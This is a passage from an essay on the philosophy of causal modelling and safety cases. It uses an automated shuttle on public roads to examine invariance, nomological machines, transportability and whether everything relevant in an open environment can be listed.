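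Elga uses an argument from Michael Strevens to explain why the figure settles at one half. If a dartboard has an extremely fine black-and-white checkerboard pattern, about half the darts will land on black, whoever throws them, because no player can aim at a single tiny square. This requires only that the chance of hitting a given spot changes little from one square to the next. In the amplifier, tiny differences in the surroundings correspond to where the darts land, and the outcomes alternate just as finely between beep and whistle.

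The shuttle's noise term U_B likewise represents many small influences as chance, and Elga's gambler suggests a way to check that assumption. If a detectable condition, such as a cold morning, shifts the braking equation's errors in one direction, the model should include that condition as a variable with its own arrow.

Elga also discusses cases that fit less neatly. In the 1970s, casino roulette wheels looked like uniform chance devices to almost everyone, but the starting speeds of the wheel and the ball gave significant information about which quarter of the wheel the ball would land in. Gamblers tried to use this against Las Vegas casinos. Elga puts fluttering leaves, light bulbs about to burn out and crash-prone computers in the same group. A modeller can treat them as deterministic, with many arrows and complicated dispositions, or as chancy, which is much simpler but less accurate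 and less general. Which is better depends partly on how much the people concerned can find out.

### Why a bigger model is not always the answer

A causal model can be expanded to include what it left out, but Pearl (2009) argues in *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect* that nothing causal would remain in a model of the entire universe: "causality disappears because interventions disappear". An intervention comes from outside the model, and a model of everything has no outside. In practice, scientists choose a piece of the universe to study and summarise the rest as boundary conditions.

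A scientist's choice of what to study affects which way the causal arrows point. Pearl illustrates this with a drawing by Descartes of a person whose eye and hand are directed at an object. If the scientist studies the object, the hand's movement causes a light ray to change angle. If the scientist studies the brain, the light ray causes the hand to move.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Pearl's mathematics does not strictly require anything outside the modeled system, since one can write do(X = x) in a model of any size. But nobody could intervene on the universe as a whole. No engineer will ever come close to modeling the whole universe, so this limit is no objection to adding a variable for ice. It does mean that completeness is the wrong standard for a causal model, since every useful model has a boundary and assumes something about what crosses it.

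In *Causal Content and Global Laws* (2018), the philosopher of physics Jenann Ismael rejects the assumption, which she traces to Russell, that the most basic laws are those describing how the whole world evolves. In her example, such a law keeps two quantities in fixed proportion, so they never vary separately. We may then be able to use the law to predict a later event perfectly without learning which quantity causes it, or whether the quantities and the event all have a common cause.

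If the shuttle's controller always set the speed in exact proportion to the visibility, the engineers could predict collisions from the record of normal operation but couldn't tell how much of the danger came from fog and how much from speed. To separate the two effects, they would have to hold one variable fixed and vary the other, which never happens in the assembled system.

Ismael's own example is a washing machine. A single equation might give the machine's state at any time from its state at any other, which would be enough for prediction. But to repair the machine, a mechanic needs a diagram of its parts and needs to know how each part would respond if its input changed independently of the rest. Scientists learn how parts respond by isolating them as well as they can, usually in a laboratory, and changing their inputs. They then combine the results, which is why engineers can build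 a bridge unlike any earlier one and expect it to stand. For the same reason, the braking tests on an icy track were informative about a route where nobody had driven on ice.

Ismael argues that physicists get their ideas about which worlds are possible from what they know about the parts. This is a reply to the possible objection that the laws for whole worlds contain the same information if every way of rearranging the parts is a possible world.

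She places causal structure in what she calls open subsystems, but by "open" she means only that a system takes inputs from outside. She does not mean that unlisted influences can affect it at any time, as they can on a public road. Her account therefore supports causal claims about the brakes more strongly than claims about the street. A brake on a test rig has a few known inputs, which an engineer can vary one at a time.

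### Isolated from what, and how closely?

Russell himself saw that isolation comes in degrees. He called a system relatively isolated during some period if it would behave in the same way, within a stated margin of error, whatever the rest of the universe was like. In symbols, let B(w) be the shuttle's braking distance from a given speed when the rest of the universe is in state w. The braking distance is relatively isolated if there is a fixed value B₀ such that

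|B(w) − B₀| ≤ δ for every w

where δ is the margin of error. If some states would break this limit, but there is reason to believe that they do not occur during the period, Russell called the system practically isolated. Brakes are at best practically isolated, since an earthquake would certainly affect them.

Whether a system counts as practically isolated depends on δ and on the quantity in question. The Moon's varying pull can change the shuttle's 7 m stopping distance by about a thousandth of a millimetre, which is too little to matter for safety. The same pull produces the tides, so the operator of a flood barrier must account for it. Russell likewise wrote that the Earth is isolated with respect to falling bodies but not tides. He thought it was practically isolated with respect to economic life too, but added that it would not have been if the economist Jevons had been right that sunspots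 cause commercial crises.

The frequency of interference matters as well as its size. If interference makes a braking equation inaccurate once in 10,000 trips, the equation is still excellent for planning a timetable, but it cannot by itself support a claim that injuries happen less than once in a million trips.

Russell also warned that nobody can prove in advance that a system is isolated. People infer it from having found approximate regularities for that system alone, or deduce it from wider laws and facts about the surroundings, as astronomers can for the solar system. Eagle makes a related point using a model that contains only a mosquito and a net, where physics implies that the mosquito cannot get through. In the wider world, many physically possible events could make a hole in the net. People rightly ignore most of them as unlikely, but that judgement rests on a probability distribution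 over the surroundings, which the laws of motion don't supply. A proof about the shuttle also needs support from evidence about what happens on the route.

### People, markets and attackers

Elga discusses people as observers and gamblers, but never as systems to be predicted. Applying his two classes to people is therefore an inference from his definitions, and the classes fit people poorly.

Light and sound are the main influences that reach a pedestrian at the kerb from a distance, so in one sense she is like a detector. But the light from her phone may carry news of a cancelled train, a football result or a rumour from another continent, and any of these could send her running across the road. A modeller could draw a single arrow from the phone to the pedestrian. However, predicting what she will do requires knowing what is on the screen, and a practically unlimited number of things could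 affect what appears there.

People are not reliably quasi-chancy either. Suppose crowds block each of ten shuttles on 1% of days, and the operator has enough staff to handle three blocked shuttles at once. If the blockages are independent, four or more shuttles will be blocked on about two days in a million. If the crowds all come out for the same events, all ten shuttles may be blocked together on one day in a hundred. Each shuttle's own record could look the same in both cases. But in the second case, a gambler with a calendar of local events would make money betting on the blockages, so the crowds fail Elga's test for behaving like a chance device.

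The engineers can add the calendar to their model, which helps with a pattern somebody has already noticed. People also change their habits in response to the system. Once pedestrians learn that the shuttle always stops for them, more may step out in front of it, and the old figures no longer apply.

Many causal claims about people are still dependable. Eagle gives an example from public health, where strong statistics and a plausible mechanism support the link between mosquito nets and fewer cases of childhood malaria. It also helps that mosquitoes do not change their behavior in response to published studies. Such claims are safest when people have little reason to change their behavior, or when the outcome depends mainly on something other than their choices.

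Few people can reliably predict tomorrow's prices in financial markets, but this unpredictability has a different source from the Brownian amplifier's. Traders look for patterns in prices and bet on them, which tends to remove the patterns. The resulting odds are only as stable as the traders' behaviour. If many traders sell on the same news, price changes that had looked independent will happen together.

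Attackers are the worst fit for the argument for stable odds, because they search for the conditions under which a system fails. Suppose a program crashes on one in every million inputs. With ordinary users, its owner can reasonably treat the crashes as chance. But an attacker who finds one of those inputs can send it repeatedly and crash the unchanged program every time. In terms of the dartboard, the attacker is a player who can hit a single tiny square. The argument depends on there being no such player, so a failure rate measured in ordinary use places no limit on the rate under attack.

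## Do causal laws need a stable arrangement that produces them?

Elga's rock stays where it is without anyone's help, but Nancy Cartwright thinks that most of the causal regularities people use every day depend on a stable arrangement that produces them. Pressing a toaster's lever browns a slice of bread because someone built the toaster to work that way, and pressing almost any other lever wouldn't brown it. If the regularities in the shuttle's safety case are like this, the engineers have to know what produces them before they can say where the regularities will hold.

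### Parts, capacities, arrangement and shielding

*Where do laws of nature come from?*, a chapter of Cartwright's book *The Dappled World* (1999), defines a nomological machine as a fixed (enough) arrangement of components with stable (enough) capacities that, in the right sort of stable (enough) environment, produces regular behaviour when it operates repeatedly. Scientists record this behaviour as a law. Cartwright includes "(enough)" because no real machine is perfectly fixed or stable.

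The shuttle's brakes, whose parts include pads, discs, fluid and tyres, are a machine of this kind. In *Can Structural Equations Explain How Mechanisms Explain?*, Cartwright describes a capacity as stable when it makes the same contribution to an effect in many different arrangements, whatever the overall result. On the icy test track, the brakes slowed the shuttle at 1 m/s². On an equally icy 10% downhill slope, the brakes would contribute the same amount, but gravity would speed the shuttle up by almost as much, so it would hardly slow down. The arrangement determines which capacities act together. In this case their contributions add, but Cartwright admits that nobody has found such a neat rule for most machines.

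Shielding keeps out whatever would upset the result, as the seals on the brake lines keep out air and water. Cartwright's examples of nomological machines include an ordinary battery, the planetary system, seeds and hospital admission systems, so a nomological machine need not be built by people or have metal parts.

In *Ceteris paribus laws need machines to generate them* (2014), Pemberton and Cartwright explain that a machine's results can vary between runs because its parts are worn, its layout differs slightly, the event that starts it is stronger or weaker, or something outside disturbs it. A modeller can deal with a known disturbance by describing a larger machine that includes it. For example, Kepler's law that a planet moves in an ellipse comes from a machine with two parts, the planet and its sun, and adding the other planets makes the prediction more accurate. But more specific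 arrangements occur less often, so there are fewer chances to use the resulting laws.

### A question about buckets

Cartwright argued this point against causal graphs in *The Limits of Exact Science* (1999) by comparing two of them. Pearl's graph shows how soil fumigants affect oat yields by way of eelworms, and she says she knows too little about eelworms to tell where its arrows come from. She can tell exactly where her own graph comes from, because she includes a drawing of the machine that generates it. The fixed arrangement of the machine's parts determines the arrows and is also why probabilities for the variables make sense.

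Cartwright argues that without a machine, there may be no probability to ask about. Suppose someone drops six balls into a bucket and asks how probable it is that another bucket, ten feet away, will rise by six inches. She thinks this question makes no sense unless the person has in mind some device to which the buckets are attached. Similarly, people can talk about the probability of drawing two red balls from an urn of known composition, but the probability of 6% inflation next year presupposes a particular set of institutions.

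The answer to the bucket question depends on whether anything connects the two buckets, which the question doesn't specify. If nothing does, they don't affect each other, for the reasons Elga gave, and the probability is practically zero. If a rope over a pulley joined them, the probability might be close to one. The frequency among all the pairs of buckets in the world would be useless for predicting what any particular pair will do. The shuttle's rate of 2.8 collisions per 10,000 trips likewise holds for a certain bus on a certain route, with its maintenance schedule and its traffic.

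### One equation for every developing country

Cartwright's main example in that paper is Sri Lanka, a poor country that had long spent heavily on health care, education and food vouchers and that scored well on measures of welfare. To find out whether the spending was responsible, some social scientists would estimate one equation for all developing countries:

H_it = α_t + βY_it + δE_it + λ_i + u_it

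Here H is the standard of living in country i in year t, Y is income per head and E is social spending. The term α_t stands for technological progress, λ_i for permanent differences between countries, and u_it for random error. If the estimate of δ is large and positive, the researchers conclude that social spending raises welfare.

Cartwright took the equation from a paper in which Anand and Kanbur criticise the economist Amartya Sen, and she calls the method "crazy". The λ term allows countries to start from different levels, but δ is the same for all of them. Suppose the same increase in spending adds two years to life expectancy in a country with well-staffed clinics and nothing in a country without them. If the two countries have equal weight in the data, the estimated gain will be one year, which is wrong for both.

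Sen proposed different causal relations for different countries. Cartwright reports his view that in South Korea, growing exports increased the demand for labour, and the resulting jobs reduced poverty. This happened alongside rapid investment, a suitably educated workforce and government control of the organised banks. In her terms, these background factors formed the machine, and exports would not necessarily have reduced poverty without them.

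An economist could respond by giving each country its own δ. That would remove the false average, but it would require enough data from each country and a reason to think that the country's institutions had not changed while the data were collected. Cartwright allows for a shared equation, but she asks for evidence that the frequencies are stable and some understanding of the structure the countries share. She found neither in the literature she reviewed. An operator who pooled collision figures from shuttles in ten cities would need the same kind of evidence and understanding for those cities.

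### Causal laws as guides to action

Ten years later, Cartwright (2009) went further in *How To Do Things With Causes*, arguing that causal laws "are not an especially good guide to effective strategy". This was partly a criticism of her own early work, in which she had said that people need causal laws because correlations don't tell them what to do.

Her mistake, as she now saw it, was to confuse testing a cause with using one. To test whether C causes E, a scientist holds E's other causes fixed, in some state K, and checks whether

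P(E | C, K) > P(E | not-C, K)

But someone who introduces C in practice usually changes other things as well. The background becomes some new state L, and the probabilities themselves may change from P to P′. The comparison that matters is then

P′(E | C, L) > P(E | not-C, K)

and the test does not establish it. California cut class sizes throughout the state within a short time, hoping to improve reading. Halving the classes doubled the number of teachers and classrooms that schools needed, and there were not enough of either. Poor teaching and poor facilities offset the benefit of small classes, and reading scores did not improve as intended.

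Cartwright finds two general weaknesses in causal laws. They are local, since the lever on her car's floor makes the car accelerate while an identical lever on a toaster does not. They are also fragile, because using them can break them. Winding up a toy soldier makes it march only if nobody winds it too tightly. The economist Robert Lucas had similarly argued that regularities in an economy arise from the decisions of many people, who may decide differently once the government acts on those regularities.

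The usual remedy is to rely only on causal laws that are invariant, meaning that they still hold when someone acts on them. Cartwright accepts that invariance is enough for an effective strategy, but she argues that this does not justify relying on causal laws in particular, because an invariant relation is a good guide whether or not it is causal. A pilot may steer by keeping a needle centred on a dial, although the needle does not turn the aircraft. This works because the steering mechanism is built so that the pilot can centre the needle only by adjusting something that also turns the aircraft.

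This argument undervalues causal knowledge. The pilot can trust the needle only because an engineer understood what moves both the needle and the aircraft. Pushing the needle with a finger would not turn the aircraft. Cartwright would agree that the engineer's understanding is essential, but she calls it knowledge of a machine and its capacities, and insists that it does not consist of more causal laws.

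Cartwright's practical complaint, that invariance is difficult to recognise beforehand, is harder to answer. Statistical tests for invariance apply to a limited range of cases, and they show that a relation has held, whereas people about to act need to know whether it will hold. With a toaster, they can look at the label, read the manual or check for damage. A safety case has to be convincing before the bus runs, so the people writing it face the same problem.

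### Woodward on limited invariance

In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (2000), Woodward develops in detail the idea that a causal relation can be useful without holding everywhere. He counts a relation as causal if it continues to hold under at least some interventions on its variables. Within that range, people can use it to explain and control things.

He takes an example from Trygve Haavelmo, one of the founders of econometrics. Someone drives a car on a flat, dry road and measures its top speed for each position of the accelerator pedal. The curve would fail on a hill, in a headwind or with dirty spark plugs, and stamping on the pedal hard enough would break the mechanism. Yet within its range the curve correctly predicts what pressing the pedal will do. By contrast, nailing a barometer's needle to "low" has no effect on the chance of a storm, so the relation between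 the reading and the weather fails the test completely.

Invariance also comes in degrees. The ideal gas law fails when molecules take up much of the space or attract one another strongly. The van der Waals equation corrects for both effects, so it holds wherever the ideal gas law does and in some other conditions too. Similarly, Haavelmo's engineering principles hold under more changes than the pedal curve does, since they describe how the parts of the car work even when other parts change.

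Woodward and Cartwright agree about what happens when someone presses the pedal. Woodward is right that the relation is causal and can be useful despite its narrow range. But the range is part of the claim, and somebody has to find out what it is. The pedal curve alone does not show that headwinds could cause trouble. An engineer would expect that from the deeper principles, and knowing those is close to what Cartwright means by understanding the machine.

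### When causes share their parts

The speed-cap calculation depended on each equation describing an autonomous mechanism. Many users of causal models assume this always holds, an assumption called modularity. It requires either that each equation can change without the others changing, or that each effect has its own cause that can vary without influencing the other effects.

In *Modularity* (2001), Cartwright offers her toaster as a counterexample. When the bread is done, a lever moves, which pushes the rack open and breaks the circuit. The lever plainly causes the rack to move, but because the two are bolted together, nothing in a working toaster can move the rack separately. Her discussion of a carburettor in *Causation* shows that engineers give one part several effects because a separate part for each would take up more space and material. The shape of one narrow passage in the carburettor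 affects both how much air flows through and how strongly that air sucks petrol out of a nozzle. Widening the passage to let more air through might well reduce the amount of petrol, because the suction would fall.

Anyone with a spanner could undo the bolt, but Cartwright answers that this would change the toaster's causal laws, because the bolt is the reason the toaster has those laws and not one of the causes at work in it. Daniel Hausman, another defender of modularity, argues that the full cause of anything is so complicated that two effects will nearly always have some separate influences. Cartwright finds this plausible for one-off events but not for repeatable behaviour that depends on a single structure.

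Whether the shuttle is modular depends on its design. If its controller drags the brakes, speed and braking distance depend on the same part. Cartwright accepts the use of modularity where a system has it, and designers can provide it. Wartime radar sets developed at MIT apparently had separate parts for separate functions so that crews in remote places could repair them. When a system is designed this way, engineers can check the modularity assumption against the drawings.

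### When effects of one cause stay linked

Programs that infer causal graphs from data usually rely on another assumption, the causal Markov condition. Under this condition, once a variable's direct causes are known, only its effects can give further information about it. For example, if low air pressure causes both a falling barometer and a storm, someone who knows the pressure learns nothing more about the storm from the barometer.

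Cartwright objects that the causal Markov condition can fail when a cause works only some of the time, because the cause may produce its effects together. Suppose a chemical process succeeds in 80% of batches, and every successful batch yields both a product and a pollutant, while a failed batch yields neither. The condition implies that, given that the process ran, both will appear in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of batches, but they actually appear together in 80%.

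A defender of the condition can add a variable for whether the reaction took place. Once its value is known, the product gives no further information about the pollutant, and the condition holds again. Cartwright's counterexample therefore needs a process with no such intermediate step, in which chance produces both effects at once. It is debatable whether there are many such processes, but omitting a real intermediate step from the model causes the same error.

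Cartwright also disputed Hausman and Woodward's general proof of the causal Markov condition. In *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition* (1999), they argued that nobody can give up the condition without also giving up the idea that causes can be used to manipulate their effects. After Cartwright criticized the argument, they acknowledged gaps in it and restated it in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004). She replied in *From metaphysics to method* (2006) that the proof was invalid, and that its premise was about which relations count as causal, not whether people can use causes to manipulate effects.

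The shuttle's engineers do not need to settle this. A modeller who knows that two effects occur together can correlate their noise terms. Cartwright also points out that an ideal randomised experiment gives the right answer in typical cases where the condition fails, because the experiment's justification does not depend on the condition. The objection matters more to anyone who hopes to infer a causal graph from the shuttle's logs. Her list of problem cases also includes data from populations with different causal structures, such as trips on several dissimilar routes.

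### Writing the machine into the model

In her reply to the philosopher Peter Menzies, who had used structural equations to describe mechanisms, Cartwright considers whether the arrangement could be one more variable in a causal model. Her example is a pencil sharpener invented by the cartoonist Rube Goldberg. Flying a kite pulls open a door, which lets moths out of a cage. The moths eat a flannel shirt, and after several more steps a woodpecker sharpens the pencil.

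One can write an equation for each step, and together they imply that the pencil is sharp if the kite flies, or S = K. The equations also correctly imply that the pencil will stay blunt if someone holds the door shut, but they contain nothing about the pulleys. If a pulley splits, the door stays closed even when the kite flies, and the owner has to know how the machine is put together to find the fault.

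Cartwright concedes that a modeller can add a variable M that equals 1 when the whole machine is in order and 0 otherwise, so that S = M × K. She also says that there is no fact of the matter about whether to describe the world with machines and laws or with equations alone. But M leaves out everything the owner needs to know, and there may be no meaningful probability that M equals 1. The shuttle's braking equation could include an M too, but the engineers would still have to list what must be in order for M to equal 1, and inspect it.

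### Carrying a result to another place

Pearl and his fellow computer scientist Elias Bareinboim have developed the most precise account of when a causal result still holds in a different setting. They complain that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Warning that a result might not generalise sounds prudent, while stating the conditions under which it would generalise invites criticism. Their paper *External Validity* (2014) states those conditions formally, under the name "transportability".

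Their leading example is a randomised trial of a treatment X in Los Angeles. The researchers know its effect on an outcome Y in each age group Z, and they want to predict the effect in New York, where people are older on average. They draw a selection diagram, which is an ordinary causal graph with square markers added wherever the two places may differ:

■ → Z,  Z → X,  Z → Y,  X → Y

The marker points to age because the age distributions differ. No marker points to Y, and this absence is an assumption that people of the same age respond to the treatment in the same way in both cities. If it is true, the effect in New York, written with an asterisk, is

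P*(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | do(X), Z = z) · P*(Z = z)

Suppose that 80% of treated people under 50 recover, and 50% of older treated people do. If 70% of people in Los Angeles are under 50, the overall recovery rate there is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 50 = 71%. If only 40% of New Yorkers are under 50, we can predict a rate of 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 50 = 62% for New York without repeating the trial.

The shuttle's operator could do the same for a foggier town. With fog on half of all trips, the shuttle would have 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 collisions per 10,000 trips under the speed cap, instead of 2.8. This calculation is valid only if no marker points to braking distance or collisions. If the new town has steeper streets, a marker would point to braking distance, and the calculation would not be valid.

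*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives a procedure for determining, from any selection diagram, whether two places have enough in common to transfer an experimental result from one to the other. Pearl's *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) reports a proof that the underlying criterion is necessary and sufficient for transferring causal effects. If the criterion fails, no other analysis of the same data can justify the transfer without further assumptions.

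But researchers cannot always work out the diagram from the data. Suppose both cities record language skills instead of age. These skills are correlated with age but do not affect recovery, and they differ between the two cities. If New Yorkers are the same age as Angelenos and learn languages younger, the original 71% carries over unchanged, but it may not if New Yorkers are older. Pearl and Bareinboim show that the recorded figures can fit both explanations equally well, so the researchers must already know why the cities differ.

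Cartwright would probably press her case here. Pemberton and Cartwright describe a programme in Tamil Nadu, in southern India, that gave mothers financial help and taught them about nutrition. Malnutrition among their children fell markedly. The same programme failed in Bangladesh, where mothers-in-law controlled the family's money and food buying, and men did the shopping. A correct selection diagram would have had a marker at the step from what the mother knows to what the child eats. To put it there, someone had to know who buys the food in Bangladesh, which they could not have learned from more trial data from Tamil Nadu.

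Pearl and Bareinboim accept much of this. They write that a selection diagram requires more demanding knowledge than an ordinary causal graph, and that any attempt to justify transferring a result needs such knowledge too. Their definition also calls for a marker wherever the two places *might* differ. A careful researcher who knew nothing about Bangladeshi families would have to put one on every variable, and then nothing learned in Tamil Nadu would carry over. If the researchers had used the method properly, they would have gone to Bangladesh to ask questions. It would have failed them only if they had assumed there was no difference wherever they had not thought to put a marker.

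### How much a critic of safety cases needs to prove

In 1999 Cartwright wrote that "we always need a nomological machine to get laws", causal or otherwise. Read as the claim that there are no causal relations without such machines, this goes too far, and further than she does. A mattress that falls off a lorry can cause a crash even if nothing like it ever happens again. Cartwright herself describes a torch that will light when she cranks its handle, but only if the battery is low. She always checks the battery before a trip, so she never cranks the handle and no regularity appears. It is still true, and worth knowing, that cranking the handle would light the torch if the battery were low. By 2009 she also made an exception for the most basic laws of physics.

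The claim that every regularity has a machine behind it is uninformative if any arrangement that behaves regularly counts as a machine. Cartwright herself calls one of her definitions "reasonable but unenlightening". The claim becomes informative when someone can describe the parts of a particular machine and what would disrupt them, as Pemberton and Cartwright do for families in Tamil Nadu.

A critic of safety cases needs only the more modest claim that the regularities in a typical safety case hold over a limited range, and that success within that range does not show where it ends. Woodward could accept this, and Pearl and Bareinboim assume such limits when they use their markers. A safety case should therefore state the range of each causal claim and give a reason to expect stability within it.

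The shuttle's engineers can meet that demand for the brakes. They can specify limits for pad wear, fluid pressure, temperature, slope and road grip, and they have physics, track tests and an inspection schedule to explain why the braking equation should hold inside those limits. If they fence off the route and clear it of ice, they are building part of the machine. Their figure for how often pedestrians step into the road has much weaker support, because it comes from counting what people did on one route over a few years. The engineers can't list the conditions that kept that figure steady or inspect them each morning.

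## Can everything that matters in an open environment be listed in advance?

The shuttle's engineers could not list all the conditions that keep pedestrians' habits steady. They would find more conditions with more time on the street, but several philosophers and scientists argue that nobody can ever finish such a list. Some mean that an engineer can never know the list is complete. Others make the much stronger but less well-supported claim that no complete list exists. One reply to both is that a safety case may not need a complete list.

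### Three conditions for a closed system

In *A Realist Theory of Science* (1975), the philosopher Roy Bhaskar set out what would make a system closed, by which he meant that one kind of event always brings another after it. Three conditions together would secure this:

- Nothing outside affects the system, or the outside influences stay constant.
- The internal make-up of each part stays the same.
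- The parts always combine in the same way to produce the behaviour of the whole.

All three fail on a public road. Gusts push the shuttle about, and its brake pads wear down. Two teenagers who would each wait at the kerb if alone may dare each other to cross.

Bhaskar noticed that, outside astronomy, strict regularities occur mostly in experiments, where scientists produce them deliberately. Yet scientists still rely on the same laws after the experiment ends and the regularity disappears. He concluded that laws describe what things tend to do, even when something else hides the effect. This view is close to Cartwright's account of capacities.

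Bhaskar argued for that conclusion about laws, but his premise that few places outside the laboratory meet the three conditions is an observation. It concerns perfect closure, whereas a braking equation needs only what Russell called practical isolation. Bhaskar also used the conditions to argue against physicalism, roughly the view that everything is physical. *Bhaskar on Open and Closed Systems* (Spurrett, 2000) critically examines that argument. A safety engineer can accept the conditions without taking a side on physicalism.

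### Models that fit the past

Earth scientists faced this problem when governments began to rely on their computer models, for instance to judge whether nuclear waste would stay contained under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Officials wanted "verified" models. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that nobody can verify a model of a natural system. Verifying a model means showing that it is true, which is possible only in a closed system, and natural systems are never closed.

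"Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences" gives the example of an author who says she will stay home and revise her paper if it rains. It rains, but a visitor finds the house empty because her mother has died. Her statement was incomplete because it left out an exception that nobody had thought to mention. If the visitor instead finds her at her desk, he can't conclude that it is raining, because she might also work on a sunny day. Similarly, a model may make correct predictions for the wrong reasons.

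Groundwater modellers measure how easily water passes through small samples of rock, then apply the results to blocks that may be kilometres across. Drilling enough holes to take these measurements everywhere could change how the water flows. Several models can therefore fit the same measurements, and two errors in one model may cancel each other out. Some hydrologists had tried to guard against these problems by adjusting a model to half of their data and testing it on the other half. According to Oreskes and colleagues, the model almost always needed more adjustment to fit the second half, so that half no longer provided an independent test.

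The logical argument applies to every claim about the natural world, including the claim that brakes slow buses, so it cannot separate good models from bad ones. Oreskes and colleagues accept that successful predictions confirm a model by degrees, and that more varied successes make a hidden flaw less likely. A safety case has to show acceptable safety, which does not require certainty. Rykiel (1996) found that some ecologists called validation essential and others called it impossible, and part of their disagreement is about what the word means.

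Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies in which hydrologists checked a groundwater model's forecasts years later. None of the models had predicted the future accurately. According to Oreskes and colleagues, the modellers in such cases had either misunderstood the system or failed to anticipate an important change. Five studies are a small sample, and they can't be used to estimate how often models of roads fail, but they show that a model can fit past data well and still be missing a cause. The paper extends its conclusion to economic and AI models in one sentence, without a separate argument.

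### A correct program and the rising moon

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large missile attack from the Soviet Union. The officers who assessed the report doubted it, partly because the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York. The station's radar was picking up its own signals reflected off the rising moon.

In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith argues that proving the warning program correct would not have prevented the alarm. People write a program in terms of a model that is supposed to fit the world. A proof of correctness shows that the program agrees with a specification, which is written in terms of the same model. Smith would call this "relative consistency". If the model leaves out the moon, the specification and the proof will leave it out too.

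Even the specification is harder to write than it looks, because requirements are easy to leave out. Smith describes a program that must take a number C and find two numbers that multiply to give C. A programmer proves that the program meets this specification, enters 14, and gets back 1 and 14, because the specification did not rule out 1. Such omissions are more common in more complex settings. A contract for a refrigerator might fix its temperature, power use and volume, but nobody would think to say that it must not fling objects across the kitchen when the door opens, or what should happen if a customer puts a running toaster inside.

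Simulations do not ensure that everything relevant has been listed, because people build them from models too. If the shuttle's simulator has no mirrors at bends, a million simulated trips will not reveal how a mirror affects the cameras. Nancy Leveson, who studies accidents involving software, offers some empirical support for this point. In a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, she writes that virtually all such accidents stem from unsafe requirements, so the programs were working as specified.

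Smith's argument that a proof covers only the model, not the world, is sound, and the defenders of guaranteed safe AI accept it. His closing remark that "there will always be another moon-rise" is a forecast from experience. Every model leaves things out, but this does harm only when those things matter, and Smith thinks some domains are much easier to model than others. He lists warehouse inventories and the flight paths of aircraft approaching an airport among the "systematic" ones, where people have already settled which objects and properties count. Negotiating a conflict is at the other extreme.

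### The boat that might have a leak

Early AI researchers ran into the same difficulty when they tried to write common sense in logic. They called it the qualification problem, because a rule about what an action achieves seems to need an endless list of qualifications. John McCarthy explains it with an old puzzle in *Missionaries and Cannibals* (McCarthy, 1996), the online version of part of a 1980 paper. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank.

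Someone who poses a puzzle about crossing a river by boat can never finish ruling out, one at a time, everything the puzzle leaves unstated. A solver might propose walking to a bridge upstream, which the puzzle neither mentions nor excludes. If the questioner rules out bridges, the solver can suggest a helicopter. When told the proper solution, the solver can object that the boat may leak or have no oars, and then that a sea monster might swallow it.

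McCarthy's remedy is to state the rule with a placeholder for whatever might go wrong:

if there is a boat, and no z prevents its use, then people can cross

Using a method McCarthy called circumscription, the program then concludes that there is no such z, unless the known facts require one. If someone later mentions a leak, the program withdraws the conclusion. This cannot happen in ordinary logic, where adding a premise never overturns a valid proof. McCarthy treats the step as a rule of inference in a puzzle, because everyone understands that the puzzle contains only what the text mentions, but as only "a rule of conjecture" at a real river. When the shuttle's engineers prove something from their four equations, they make the same conjecture about the street, whether or not they write it down.

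McCarthy argues that people settle on the normal reading of the puzzle before they think about bridges, so they are not rejecting a bridge as improbable. A bridge is not yet among the outcomes to which they could assign probabilities.

The statistician Leonard Savage had made a similar point in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which gave the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty its modern form. In his best-known example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has to decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. This is a small world with two states, a good egg and a rotten one. Each state covers countless more detailed possibilities, which make up what Savage called the grand world and later writers call a large world. For example, neither state specifies whether a dinner guest is allergic to eggs.

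In Savage's theory, the cook should weigh the consequences of each action by the probabilities of the states. He thought it would be absurd to apply this method to the large world, where she would have to plan for everything that could ever happen to her. But he could give no general rule for choosing a small world that is good enough, and he suspected that the choice depends on judgement and experience. He and McCarthy showed that people stop listing possibilities long before the list is complete, and that neither logic nor probability theory provides a rule for where to stop, though neither man claimed that a complete list is impossible.

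### Uses that nobody has thought of

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman makes the strongest claim, that the future of the living world is "unprestatable". Nobody can state beforehand what the possibilities are, let alone how likely each one is. Organs often take on new uses. Three small bones in the human ear, for instance, evolved from the jaw bones of an early fish. In *Physics and Five Problems in the Philosophy of Mind* (2009), Kauffman asks whether anyone could list all the new uses that might evolve for the parts of the human body alone. He argues that without such a list there is no sample space and so no probabilities, and hence that no law can govern evolution of this kind.

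Kauffman has since developed the argument with the computer scientist Andrea Roli, and he also applies it to economies. *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013) describes how crowded apartments and the arrival of the iPad made a new kind of business possible. *A Holistic, Non-algorithmic View of Cultural Evolution* (2014) gives the example of a screwdriver, which someone could tie to a stick, use to spear fish, and rent out for 5% of the catch. People near the shuttle's route might likewise learn that a person standing in front of it can hold up the whole street, and start blocking it as a form of protest.

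Being unable to list every outcome does not by itself rule out assigning probabilities, because an engineer can always complete the sample space by adding an outcome called "anything else". But she has no way to estimate how probable that outcome is or how much harm it would do, since it covers things with nothing in common. This is bad for a safety case, though not as bad as having no probabilities at all.

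The first premise, that nobody could list the uses, rests mainly on examples and on questions that the reader can't answer. These show that no one has a method for making the list, not that no method could exist. *Biocosmology* (2022) makes this distinction when it calls laws that predict the growth of biological complexity "at the very least" a practical impossibility and adds that some people think them impossible even in principle. An early critic, Rosinger (2009), doubted that Kauffman's proposal could support a rigorous science.

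Palessandro (2026), in *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit*, tests the claim mathematically. A description of a system sorts its exact states into groups and ignores the differences within each group, as "foggy" and "clear" do for the street. There are 15 ways to sort four states and 115,975 ways to sort ten. The number is finite for any finite system, so a complete list of possible descriptions exists. If the system is also deterministic, it must eventually repeat itself, and a long enough search would show which variables will ever matter. In practice, the search may need more time, memory or energy than anyone has.

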